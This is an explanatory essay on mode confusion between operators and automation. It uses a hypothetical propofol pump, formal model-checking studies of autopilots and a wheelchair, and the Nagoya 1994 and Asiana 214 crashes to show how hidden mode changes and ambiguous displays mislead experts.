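# Mode confusion and shared control between expert operators and automated systems when decisions take seconds

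## Modes, control authority and handoffs explained

Mode confusion occurs when an operator thinks an automated machine is in one mode, or expects it to behave as if it were, when it is in another. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, know the problem from text editors and from airliner cockpits, where the consequences are far graver. It is now a concern in hospitals too, where anesthesiologists and intensive care staff increasingly supervise machines that adjust drugs or breathing support automatically. When the machines reach their limits, they return the job to a person, sometimes with little time to spare.

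The terms are easier to explain with an imaginary pump that delivers propofol, a drug that keeps a patient unconscious during surgery. The pump has three modes. In MANUAL, the clinician sets the infusion rate and the pump keeps to it. In AUTO, the clinician sets a target and a controller sets the rate from a brain-activity index. A monitor computes this index from the brain's electrical signals, and it falls as anesthesia deepens. The pump switches itself to HOLD when the index signal disappears, for example because an electrode has come loose, and continues at the last rate the controller computed.

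A mode is a state in which a machine follows a particular set of rules, so the same input or event can have a different effect in another mode. For example, the surgeon's first cut tends to rouse the brain. In AUTO, the index rises and the pump gives more propofol. In MANUAL, the index also rises, but the rate stays where the clinician set it. In HOLD, the rate also stays the same, but there is no index to watch.

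Now suppose the electrode came loose five minutes ago, while the anesthesiologist was preparing another drug, and the anesthesiologist still believes the pump is in AUTO. This false belief is mode confusion, and so far it has harmed no one. When the surgeon cuts and the anesthesiologist leaves the pump alone, expecting the controller to respond, the confusion leads to a mode error. A mode error is an action, or a failure to act, that would have been right in the mode the operator believed was active but is wrong in the actual one. A long time can pass between confusion and error, and an observer who counts only errors will miss any confusion that ends before the surgeon cuts.

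Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, define mode awareness, the opposite of mode confusion, as a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what an automated system does. The operator has to know which mode is active, what the machine does in that mode and what will make the mode change. An anesthesiologist can read the word HOLD correctly and still wrongly assume that the pump has stopped infusing.

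The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists complacency and automation bias among the hazards of automation. Complacency means monitoring a machine less often or less carefully because the operator believes it is accurate, a belief that a reliable machine encourages. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, without checking it. For example, a complacent anesthesiologist might not look at the pump for ten minutes, while one with automation bias might look and accept an index in the normal range even though the patient has begun to move.

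### From text editors to cockpits

In 1981, the programmer Larry Tesler defined a mode as a lasting state of the interface with "no role other than to place an interpretation on operator input." Mode errors predate the machines in which they are now dangerous. Tesler, who later worked at the Xerox research center in Palo Alto, and other programmers encountered them in the 1960s, when people began to type commands into computers interactively. His 2012 retrospective, *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste*, describes an early editor, NLS, in which nearly every keystroke or click outside text entry changed the mode. To delete a word, the user typed D and W, clicked on the word and confirmed. Because the verb came first, the program had to enter a mode to wait for the object, and the user had to keep track of that mode. In editors that use plain letter keys for commands,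 a user who started typing a sentence in the mistaken belief that text entry was on would issue a string of commands instead.

Tesler's remedy was to remove modes. In Gypsy, the editor he and Tim Mott finished in early 1975, the user selected text first and then chose a command, so the common commands needed no waiting state. In a 1981 comparison by Terry Roberts and Tom Moran, experienced Gypsy users completed a set of tasks in two-thirds of the time NLS users took. But the two editors differed in more than their modes, and Tesler, who reports the result, is not a neutral source.

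In 1980, the psychologist Donald Norman gave a definition of mode error, quoted by De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*: the system behaves differently depending on its state, and the user's action does not suit the current state. This definition was concrete enough for researchers to count errors. In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) recorded a mode error whenever a person tried to move around a text while the editor was in insert mode, or tried to insert text while it was in command mode.

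All these programs responded only to their users, and Sarter and Woods argued that a concept of mode error based on them no longer fitted the machines of the 1990s. Users of a word processor worked at their own pace and had to do something to make a mode error. The flight management system of an airliner, a computer that can fly a programmed path from takeoff to landing, changes mode on the pilot's command, but also when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude or to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe state. A pilot can therefore commit a mode error by doing nothing. The manuscript, which became a journal article in 1995, is the reason to count failures to act among mode errors.

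Sarter and Woods give the example of an airliner that crashed at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude, which is a routine input. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude the crew had entered before, this input switched the automation to a mode that idled the engines and maintained speed by descending steeply. Sarter and Woods think the pilot did not expect the mode to change and so may not have watched the mode display closely. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened.

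HOLD on the imaginary pump is a mode like those in a cockpit. An anesthesiologist can end up supervising a pump in HOLD without having pressed any buttons.

### What sets the dose in AUTO

AUTO uses closed-loop control, in which a controller measures a variable, compares it with a target and adjusts its output to reduce the difference, without a human in each cycle. Seger and Cannesson (2020), in *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia*, explain this with a car's cruise control, which takes speed as its input and adjusts engine power to reach the speed the driver set. With cruise control off, the driver does the same work by watching the speedometer and pressing the pedal. An anesthesiologist running the pump in MANUAL is like that driver, even when software recommends a dose, because someone still has to act on the recommendation.

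The FDA lists other medical loops, including ventilators that adjust oxygen based on blood oxygen saturation, pumps that adjust drugs based on blood pressure, and insulin systems that respond to blood glucose. Each depends on a sensor, which can fail. A fallback mode is the state a machine enters by itself when it detects a fault and can no longer control as intended. The imaginary pump's fallback mode is HOLD.

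Freezing everything at its last value avoids sudden jumps, which makes it an attractive fallback. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026), a review of pumps that regulate blood pressure, accepts that a controller may reuse the last measured value across a very short gap in readings. It calls the practice hazardous across a long gap, because a stale value can create false confidence that the loop is stable. HOLD freezes the rate rather than the reading, but the patient's situation is much the same because the dose no longer responds to the patient's condition.

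The controller inside AUTO can be classical or learned. A classical controller applies a formula or a list of rules that an engineer wrote. One of the simplest in the review by Felippe and colleagues infused phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, at a fixed 100 micrograms per minute whenever systolic pressure fell below its baseline, and stopped when pressure rose above it. A widely used refinement is PID (proportional, integral and derivative) control, which reacts to the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. A learned controller develops its way of turning an index into a dose by training on data or simulated patients, so no engineer writes that rule down.

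Most medical loops tested so far are classical. Felippe and colleagues sort blood pressure controllers into on–off, proportional and PID types, rule-based systems for two drugs, and "multi-agent" systems, in which the agents are drugs, not AI agents. For depth of anesthesia, the 2025 modeling study *Modeling drug retention as memory effects in obese patients* notes that most systems rely on PID and that clinical trials are still limited. Eichhorn (2026), in *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"*, reports on a meta-analysis that found only 17 trials with 1,898 patients.

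Learned controllers are newer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Panousis and colleagues (2010) tested one on human volunteers. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error against a score. Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) followed with a long journal paper under the same main title. Most later work has been done in simulation. The 2025 review *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* tabulates five studies, of which four used simulations and the fifth, in a clinical setting, concerned prediction of the brain-activity index. Boston Intelligent Medical Research Center has registered a trial that directly compares a learned system with clinicians, *Reinforcement Learned Automatic Anesthesia System During Painless Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*. The trial, with 164 participants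 and a start date of May 2025, was listed as recruiting, with no posted results.

Regulators have also treated learned controllers separately. The FDA's guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning and asks manufacturers who use it to discuss their design and test plans with the agency. Results from a PID loop are weak evidence about a learned controller, even if the button for each is labeled AUTO.

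### Who has control

Control authority is the power to determine what is done, including whose command takes effect when operator and machine disagree. In MANUAL, the anesthesiologist has this authority. In AUTO, it is divided between the controller, which determines the rate from moment to moment, and the anesthesiologist, who sets the target and can switch the pump back to MANUAL at any time. In HOLD, the controller has stopped controlling the rate, so the anesthesiologist has full authority but may not know that anyone needs to use it.

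The pump is a traded-control device. In traded control, the operator and the machine take turns controlling the task. In shared control, they act on it at the same time and their inputs combine. De Winter and colleagues take this distinction from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 work. A shared-control version of the pump might keep the controller running and add the anesthesiologist's manual adjustment, up or down, to its rate. The better-known example of shared control is a steering wheel with a motor that pushes gently toward the middle of the lane. The driver can yield to the push or resist it, and the car follows the combined force.

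De Winter and colleagues object to the common use of "shared control" for any arrangement in which an imperfect machine needs a human. They exclude warning systems because these only advise, and the fast computers that stabilize some military aircraft because no pilot could do that part of the flying alone. A single car can combine shared and traded control. If the wheel guides the driver's hands while adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car in front, driver and machine share the steering and trade control of the speed. In the driving experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), participants saw their responsibility as supervising under traded control and correcting under shared control.

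Taking turns requires handoffs, which here means transfers of control between operator and machine in either direction, not transfers of patients between hospital teams. Pressing AUTO hands the infusion to the controller. A handoff from the machine to the operator is called a takeover. Maggi, Romano and colleagues, who write about automated cars, give two reasons for takeovers: the car meets conditions it can't handle, or something in it malfunctions. Drivers therefore have to be ready for both planned and unplanned takeovers. The pump's HOLD is only half of an unplanned takeover, because the controller has released control but the anesthesiologist won't take over until they notice.

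### How much time there is

The time budget runs from the first sign that action is needed to the moment when action comes too late. It has to cover the time the operator takes to notice the sign, work out what the machine is doing, decide and act, and then the time the aircraft or patient takes to respond. Each figure in the table covers part of this sequence.

| Task | Time | What the figure covers | Source |
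|---|---|---|---|
| Landing approach with engines at idle (Bangalore) | 10 seconds | From the crew's discovery to impact | Sarter and Woods |
| Blood pressure, PID loop with a catheter in an artery | 10–30 seconds | From detecting a change to the effect of treatment | Felippe and colleagues |
| Blood pressure, automatic loop with an inflating cuff | 2–4 minutes | From detecting a change to the effect of treatment | Felippe and colleagues |
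| Blood pressure, clinician adjusting drugs by hand | Over 2 minutes | From the onset of low pressure to the clinician's response | Felippe and colleagues |
| Single dose of phenylephrine | 1–3 minutes | From giving the drug to its effect | Felippe and colleagues |
| Change in a norepinephrine infusion | 3–5 minutes | From changing the rate to its effect | Felippe and colleagues |

The drug's delay adds to the clinician's two minutes, so with phenylephrine, more than three to five minutes pass between the fall in pressure and the drug's effect. The 10 to 30 seconds given for the fastest loops seem inconsistent with the drug delays in the same review, because no loop can finish a correction in half a minute if the drugs take minutes to work. The figure is presumably the time to the first measurable response.

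The deadlines also differ in kind. At Bangalore, there was a last moment at which the crew could have saved the aircraft, and it had passed by the time they understood the situation. The 10 seconds were all that remained after they had spent the rest of the available time unaware of a mode change. Low blood pressure has no such clear deadline. Felippe and colleagues link organ injury and deaths to the cumulative time that patients spend at low pressure, so every additional minute may add to the harm.

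Sometimes there is too little time to hand control to a person. Cars with emergency braking stop without waiting for the driver, and de Winter and colleagues count this as traded control too, with the machine activating itself and overriding the human because time is critical.

The propofol pump is probably closer to the blood pressure loops. *Modeling drug retention as memory effects in obese patients* describes readings of the brain-activity index every 5 to 10 seconds as frequent enough for control, partly because the patient responds slowly to the drug. An anesthesiologist who finds the pump in HOLD may well have a minute or more to resolve the problem. But that time is counted from when the signal dropped out, which could have been long before anyone looked at the screen.

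## How an operator comes to be wrong about the mode

Looking at the screen helps only if the screen distinguishes the modes. Suppose the imaginary propofol pump shows the word RUNNING in both AUTO and HOLD. It enters HOLD after 15 seconds without a signal from the brain-activity monitor and stays there until someone presses a resume button, even if the signal returns. An anesthesiologist can see RUNNING beside a normal index and conclude that the controller is adjusting the dose, when the rate has not changed for an hour.

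### Two state machines

The human factors researcher Asaf Degani and his colleagues analyze such cases by describing both the machine and the operator's picture of it, or mental model, as state machines. A state machine is a set of states with rules that give the next state for each event. The pump's states are its modes, and its events include button presses and the loss and return of the signal. The operator's mental model may have fewer or different states and rules. After each event, the pump changes according to its own rules and the operator updates the model according to the rules they believe in, so mode confusion begins when the model no longer matches the pump.

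Andre and Degani (1997) write in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* that to predict what a machine will do next, a person needs an accurate model of its states and transitions, a way to sense the events that trigger the transitions, and a way to keep track of the current state. They add that the display should let the person track the state without relying on memory. An operator can therefore be wrong about the mode because they don't know a transition rule, or because the machine changes mode without a command and they miss the event. If the display looks the same in two modes, checking it will not correct the mistake.

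Degani once experienced an uncommanded mode transition in a car whose display was ambiguous. On a rainy night he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour, then pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 when traffic sped up. About 10 miles later, having forgotten the setting, he lifted his foot on an exit ramp and expected to coast. When the speed fell to 40, the cruise control took over with a jolt, and he lost control of the car as it entered an intersection, which happened to be empty. The switches looked the same whether the cruise control was only on or was ready to take over again. Andre and Degani conclude that a driver who did not remember the last transition could not have predicted what the car would do, even if he knew every rule of the system.

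Operators also lose rules they once knew. *Modeling the Human in Human Factors* (Rushby, 2001) draws on Denis Javaux's proposal that people simplify what they learned in training as they gain experience, forgetting transitions they rarely see and merging similar rules. An anesthesiologist who sees HOLD twice a year may forget the resume button, or may assume that the pump restarts by itself because other devices in the room do.

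### The pump, pair by pair

An anesthesiologist may know that HOLD exists but believe that the pump switches back to AUTO as soon as the signal returns. The pump has three modes, and the anesthesiologist can believe it is in any of the three, which makes nine pairs of actual and believed mode. Only four of these pairs can occur if this anesthesiologist alone presses the buttons and remembers doing so.

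| Actual mode | Believed mode | Screen | How the pair arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANUAL | MANUAL | MANUAL | The anesthesiologist sets the rate |
| AUTO | AUTO | RUNNING | The anesthesiologist presses AUTO |
| HOLD | HOLD | RUNNING | The signal is absent for 15 seconds, and the anesthesiologist notices |
| **HOLD** | **AUTO** | **RUNNING** | **The signal returns but nobody presses resume, or the anesthesiologist never noticed the loss** |

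In the last pair, the anesthesiologist wrongly believes that the controller is adjusting the dose. Say the electrode comes loose at 10:00. Fifteen seconds later the pump enters HOLD, and the anesthesiologist knows this, having seen the index vanish. At 10:02 the anesthesiologist presses the electrode back on and the index reappears. The anesthesiologist now believes the pump has returned to AUTO, and nothing on the screen shows that it is still in HOLD. When the surgeon cuts at 10:10, the pump does not raise the rate because it is still in HOLD.

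A separate label would remove the mismatch, however it arose, but only when the anesthesiologist next read the screen.

If the pump went back to AUTO by itself when the signal returned, the anesthesiologist's belief at 10:02 would be correct. An anesthesiologist who had missed the signal loss would still be wrong about the mode until the signal came back. This rule could also confuse a colleague trained on the old pump, who would believe the dose was fixed while the controller was changing it.

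Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, give this idea of a match a mathematical definition. They describe a system P by its traces, the sequences of events it can perform, and its failures. A failure is a pair (s, X), where X is a set of events that P may refuse after the sequence s. P refines another description S if

traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S).

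Mode confusion occurs exactly when the machine as the user perceives it (P) does not refine the machine as the user expects to perceive it (S), with both reduced to their safety-relevant behavior. P refines S if the machine does nothing the user's expectations rule out and never fails to do something they require. At 10:10 the anesthesiologist expects the pump's rate to rise with the index, but the pump is in HOLD and does not raise it.

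The definition requires the operator's mental picture to allow whatever the machine does, but the picture can allow other behavior too. An anesthesiologist who thinks "the signal is back, so the pump could be in either mode" is uncertain but not confused, because that picture allows both behaviors. Other researchers, including Degani, require the picture to match the machine exactly. Bredereke and Lankenau think this is stricter than necessary, though they accept that keeping several possibilities in mind can overload a user and lead to confusion later.

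### Searching the pairs by computer

Nine pairs can be checked by hand, but a real autopilot has too many, so model checking automates the work. A program starts from an initial pair, applies every possible event to it and to each new pair it finds, and continues until no new ones appear. It tests a condition in each pair, such as "the believed mode equals the actual mode." If the condition fails, the program prints the events that led to that pair.

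In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) applied the method to a simplified version of the MD-88 airliner's autopilot. The pilot can arm a capture function to level the aircraft off at a selected altitude. Near that altitude, the autopilot enters a special leveling mode and disarms capture. If the pilot then adjusts the climb rate, the aircraft leaves the leveling mode and climbs with no altitude limit, as one crew discovered in a NASA simulator study. Rushby modeled a pilot who believes capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude. The program found the sequence that violates this belief (arm capture, approach the altitude, change the climb rate) in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer.

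Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had found the same flaw by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft levels off. When Rushby put their repair into the model, the program found a new mismatch, in which pressing the altitude-hold button disarmed capture without the pilot expecting it. Rushby reversed that part of the repair, and another mismatch appeared, involving a second press of the capture button. After one more change, the program searched all seven remaining states and found no error. Rushby does not know how closely the model follows the real autopilot, so these results are better evidence of what the method can find than of how the MD-88 behaves.

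Some design flaws keep the operator from learning how the automation will behave. *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (Rushby, 2001) examines another widely used autopilot, in which an aircraft climbing to 27,000 feet enters capture mode at 25,000. If the pilot selects a new altitude of 26,500 while passing 26,000, the aircraft climbs there and levels off. If the pilot selects 25,500 instead, the aircraft descends there, but if the pilot selects 24,500, it climbs without limit. The autopilot compares the new altitude with the one at which capture mode began, which it never displays. A pilot who generalizes from experience will mispredict the result of selecting 24,500, and one who follows the training manual will mispredict the result of selecting 25,500. A crew had reported an unexpected climb of this kind in 1989.

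Pilots had already run into these problems, so finding them again is weak evidence that the method can predict new ones. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* has the same limitation, because Barshi, Degani and colleagues modeled the aircraft's trim system after two crashes. They found that pulling back on the control column stops the trim motor in some modes but not in others, so a pilot who does not know which system is moving the trim cannot predict whether pulling back will stop it.

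A wheelchair robot provided a better test. Its software can brake or steer around obstacles while the user holds the joystick. Lankenau, who knew the robot well, wrote down his mental model of it, and a search of about 100,000 states found two confusions that were new to him and Bredereke. He had believed that the steering always straightened when the chair stopped, but a user can turn the wheels at a standstill, which may determine whether the chair gets past an obstacle. The other problem, a delay before the user feels the chair respond, hardly matters at 6 kilometers per hour. After they had dealt with both, and with a known problem about obstacles behind the user, the search found no more confusions.

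Bredereke and Lankenau call this a proof, but only for this one user and only while his mental model stays the same. Mental models are hard to extract, and they change as people learn and forget. Rushby answers that the aim is to find flaws, not to prove their absence, so a plausible model taken from a manual is enough. That seems right for finding flaws, because a mismatch with a plausible model is a reason to reconsider the design even if few operators hold that model. But finding no mismatch shows only that the design fits the model someone wrote down.

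The analyst must also decide when a mismatch counts as an error. Rushby modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that flips the pilot's belief at random, and then gave the pilot an indicator light to consult before each action. The program found no errors, but Rushby had set it to compare the machine's state with the pilot's belief only when the pilot acted. On the pump, that test would miss the dangerous mismatch, because the anesthesiologist does nothing. To find mode errors of omission, the program has to compare state and belief after every event, including the surgeon's cut.

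Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, try to derive a model of the human operator from a simulation instead of an interview. They query a computer model of human cognition, build a small state machine from its responses, and then look for a control strategy that is safe whatever this simulated driver might do. They say that exact learning is infeasible because the cognitive model is richer than any finite state machine, and so far they have tried the approach only on a simplified driving scenario. Their state machine represents what the human will do, not what the human believes about the automation, so it complements a model of the operator's beliefs but can't replace it.

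### Blaming the design or the operator

Rushby argues that most of the automation surprises in the literature come from designs so poor that "no plausible mental model" can represent them accurately, rather than from an errant operator with an inaccurate mental model. If so, retraining the operator after an incident does not address the cause.

The argument suggests testing whether an operator could keep an accurate picture of the system with fairly simple rules, using only what the interface shows. The autopilot with the hidden altitude fails this test. The pump also fails, because someone returning from a break sees the same word and a normal index in both AUTO and HOLD. The pump would pass if the two modes had separate labels, although an anesthesiologist who misunderstood the word HOLD would still need training or a clearer label.

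It is harder to say whether "most" is right. Rushby cites analyses of three autopilots, all of which had already surprised pilots, so the analyses show that the design can be at fault but not how often it is. The wheelchair is also a counterexample, because an accurate picture of its steering was available and Lankenau had simplified it wrongly. Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson, whose criticism Bredereke and Lankenau discuss, add that people tend to notice whatever confirms the mode they expect, so they can misread a good display.

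### When the controller is learned

Model checking works on the pump because someone wrote down its modes and rules. If AUTO contains a learned controller, the switching between MANUAL, AUTO and HOLD can still be ordinary code that a program can search, but that search doesn't cover the controller's behavior inside AUTO.

Suppose the developers stop the controller's learning before the pump reaches the hospital, and a patient then arrives who is unlike any in the training data. The controller follows the same rules as before, but the dose it calculates may be poor. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a hazard analysis of AI systems, describes this kind of failure, in which the supervisor assumes that training conditions still apply, monitoring does not reveal the change, and the safety procedures are no longer valid. The pump has not changed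 mode in the ordinary sense, so the label AUTO is still correct, but it does not show the operator that the dose may be poor.

A controller that keeps learning during use can change the rules it follows. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) tested one in simulation. When the simulated system's behavior changed abruptly, the controller's predictions failed, a measure of "surprise" rose sharply, and the controller revised its internal model until performance recovered. Although the adaptation succeeded from an engineering standpoint, an operator who had learned the controller's old behavior would face a mode change with no name, button or manual entry. It would be a mode change under Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, in which two states are different modes if the machine may behave differently from then on in a way that matters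 for safety.

Hidden changes also occur in conventional controllers. A PID controller, for example, accumulates past error, so the same index can produce different infusion rates at different times. But an engineer can identify the accumulated error and display it. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that displays convey the current mode, its goals, how the machine functions in it and what will make it switch. Designers of a learned controller can state its goal, but they may have no short explanation of how it turns an index into a dose. They could display the surprise measure, which might warn operators that their understanding of the controller is out of date but would not show them how it behaves now.

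AI coding agents raise a related difficulty. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) points out that they read a request, choose an operation and run it while the user sees only a single turn in a chat window. That one display covers several stages that a person might want to supervise separately.

### Measuring what the operator believes

Researchers can't observe which mode an operator believes is active, so they infer it from behavior. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025) questions how reliable that inference is. Studies of automated driving typically record where drivers look, how they react when the automation fails, whether they turn to other activities and how they answer questionnaires. Researchers then tend to treat behavior that suits the active mode as a sign of mode awareness, and unsuitable behavior as a sign of confusion.

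A driver might answer a text message while the car is only assisting and the driver should be watching the road. The driver may believe that the car is in a fully automated mode. But they may also know the mode and decide that the message is more important, which is misuse rather than confusion. A confused driver can also do the right thing, either by luck or because the interface guides them toward it.

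Treating inaction as proof of mode confusion can produce a large counting error. Suppose 100 anesthesiologists are in a simulator, each with a pump in HOLD when the surgeon cuts. Twenty believe the pump is in AUTO, and 16 of these leave it alone. The other 80 know the mode, but 16 of them also leave the pump alone because they are busy with the airway or judge the present dose sufficient. A researcher who equates inaction with confusion would report 32 cases, only half of them real, and would miss the four confused anesthesiologists who adjusted the dose.

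Plum and Shi describe Type 1 awareness, which is knowing what a system's modes do, and Type 2 awareness, which is knowing which mode is active. An anesthesiologist who wrongly thinks the pump resumes by itself has a gap in Type 1 awareness, which leads to a false belief about the current mode. One who knows the rule but didn't notice the loss of the signal lacks only Type 2 awareness. Some researchers reserve "mode confusion" for people whose Type 1 awareness is accurate, so two studies could disagree about whether the first anesthesiologist has mode confusion.

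Plum and Shi know of no standard measure of mode awareness for driving, and they recommend combining several methods to rule out other explanations. Their paper presents an argument but reports no experiment, and they do not estimate how often behavior misleads researchers. In the pump study, a researcher could record whether the anesthesiologist looked at the mode label, then pause the simulation and ask which mode was active and what the pump would do if the index rose. But asking could itself change the anesthesiologist's awareness of the mode, because one who had not thought about it for ten minutes might work it out only on hearing the question.

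## Mode confusion in airliner cockpits

Airline accidents leave unusually good evidence of what operators believed about a machine. Airliners record their mode changes to the second, along with the pilots' conversation, and pilots who survive can tell investigators what they expected to happen. At Nagoya in 1994 and San Francisco in 2013, trained crews flying aircraft with classical controllers lost track of what the automation was doing, even though the weather was clear and the runway was in sight.

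### The autopilot, the autothrottle and the mode line

An autopilot moves the control surfaces on an aircraft's wings and tail to reach or hold a target such as an altitude, a heading or a path down to a runway. An autothrottle moves the thrust levers, which set the engines' power. A flight director draws guidance bars on the display to show the pilot where to point the aircraft, and it can stay on when the autopilot is off.

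It can be hard to tell what is controlling an airliner's speed because either the engines or the angle of the nose can do it. On an approach, the autothrottle usually holds the speed by adding or removing power. In a climb, the engines may run at fixed power while the autopilot raises the nose to slow down or lowers it to speed up. A pilot who has set a speed of 137 knots can't tell from that number whether the autothrottle, the autopilot or neither is holding it.

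The mode line (pilots call it the flight mode annunciator) is a row of abbreviations at the top of each pilot's main display, with separate entries for thrust, for turning and for climbing or descending. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, according to Daniel Boorman and Randall Mumaw of Boeing, quoted in Rosenkrans's *Autoflight Audit* (2008). When a mode changes, a green box briefly appears around the new entry.

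### Nagoya, 1994

On April 26, 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was hand-flying an approach to Nagoya, Japan, when he accidentally triggered the go lever. This lever starts a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. It sits below the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as a hand reducing power. The times in the table come from the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

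| Seconds before impact | What the machine did | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Entered go-around mode and added power | The first officer triggered the go lever, then pushed the control wheel to get back down to the glide path |
| 87 | Both autopilots came on, in go-around mode | One of the pilots engaged them, and the first officer kept pushing |
| About 69 | The autopilots had moved the stabilizer to its nose-up limit | The first officer was still pushing |
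| 56 | The stabilizer stayed at the limit | The first officer disengaged the autopilots |
| 48 | Stall protection raised the power sharply | The first officer reported that the power had risen |
| 42 | The nose kept rising | The captain took over and pushed the wheel fully forward |
| 34 | The aircraft began a steep climb | The captain gave up the landing and added power |
| 20 | The stall warning sounded | The captain had just shouted that the aircraft would stall |

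The first officer and the autopilots were moving different parts of the tail in opposite directions. Pushing the control wheel lowers the nose by tilting the elevators, the hinged panels at the back of the tail's small horizontal wing. The autopilots were trying to climb, so they tilted the whole small wing, called the stabilizer, to raise the nose. At first the two effects roughly canceled, and the aircraft began to descend as the crew wanted. But a degree of stabilizer movement has far more effect than a degree of elevator movement, and eventually the nose rose however hard the first officer pushed. He seems to have tried three times to adjust the stabilizer with its usual switch, but that switch does nothing while an autopilot is on.

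The stabilizer stayed where the autopilots had put it after they were disengaged. When the aircraft became slow and nose-high, its stall protection, which Airbus calls alpha floor, increased engine power, which pushed the nose up further. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

The captain had read the mode line correctly. When the first officer triggered the go lever, the captain told him so at once, and he pointed out go-around mode 75 and 60 seconds before impact. Yet he kept telling the first officer to push, and 47 seconds before impact he asked about "land mode," apparently puzzled that the aircraft was not descending properly. Both pilots died, so the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could only list possible explanations. The captain may not have known that the autopilots were on, or he may have thought the first officer had already left go-around mode. He may also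 have believed, from his experience on Boeing 747s, that a pilot could overpower the autopilot. The investigators could not establish which pilot had engaged the autopilots.

In Plum and Shi's terms, the captain had Type 2 awareness, at least of the label, but neither pilot seems to have had enough Type 1 awareness to know what pushing the wheel would do in go-around mode or how to leave the mode. The investigators think the crew tried to leave by selecting land mode directly, which does not work because the pilot must first select a new lateral mode (for turning) and a new vertical mode (for climbing or descending). The display could also mislead a pilot, because selecting only a new vertical mode removed the words GO AROUND from the mode line while part of the go-around function remained active.

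Three other Airbus crews, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, had also pushed or pulled against an autopilot that was moving the stabilizer the other way, and then had to control an aircraft whose attitude was changing rapidly. After the 1985 incident, Airbus made the autopilot disengage when a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force to the wheel, but not in go-around mode. In June 1993 it offered a modification that extended this to go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed it as "recommended," and China Airlines decided to install it when the flight computers next needed repair. None went for repair before the accident. The investigators believe the modification would have disengaged the autopilots and prevented the dangerous stabilizer position.

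This history supports Rushby's argument for looking at the design before blaming the operator. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission criticized the crew's understanding and coordination, but it also concluded that routine training can only partly prepare crews for such situations and asked for a review of the mode displays and warnings.

### San Francisco, 2013

On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent largely by eye. The pilot flying was an experienced captain but had only about 33 hours on the 777, and the instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time. A third pilot was observing. The official account from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is *Descent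 Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The aviation writer James Albright reproduces long passages of it, including the times used here.

Eighty-four seconds before impact, the pilot flying selected "flight level change" mode, apparently to descend faster. In this mode the aircraft climbs or descends to the altitude the crew has set. He had recently set 3,000 feet in case they had to go around. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the autothrottle added power and the autopilot raised the nose. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

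Pulling the levers back in this mode also switched the autothrottle to HOLD, in which it leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them. This happened 77 seconds before impact. HOLD appeared on the mode line in a green box for 10 seconds, and none of the three pilots noticed it. The autothrottle was no longer controlling speed, and with the autopilot off, the pilot was controlling the descent by raising or lowering the nose.

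The crew then unknowingly missed a chance to restore speed control. If both flight directors had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed-holding mode. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of switching both off on visual approaches before turning one back on, but this crew turned off only one.

Thirty-five seconds before impact, the aircraft passed 500 feet at exactly its target speed of 137 knots and almost on the correct slope. Those readings were reassuring, but the speed was still falling. The engines were at idle, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute when it needed about 700. An alert sounded 11 seconds before impact, at 114 knots, and the instructor pushed the thrust levers forward about four seconds later. The aircraft struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

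All three pilots survived, so investigators could ask what they had expected. According to the Albright extracts, the pilot flying believed the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed while it was on, and would resume control when he let go of the levers. He also expected it to add power at a minimum speed, much as alpha floor does on the Airbus A320 he had flown before. FlightGlobal reports that he was "astonished" when the speed was not maintained.

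The 777 did have a feature of roughly this kind. Cox explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the autothrottle can "wake up" when the speed falls 8 knots below the reference landing speed, or to 124 knots on this flight. The aircraft slowed through that speed about 20 seconds before impact, but the autothrottle was in HOLD, where the feature does not work. An article published by Informa Markets points out the paradox that the autothrottle would have woken up if it had been fully disconnected instead of connected and in HOLD.

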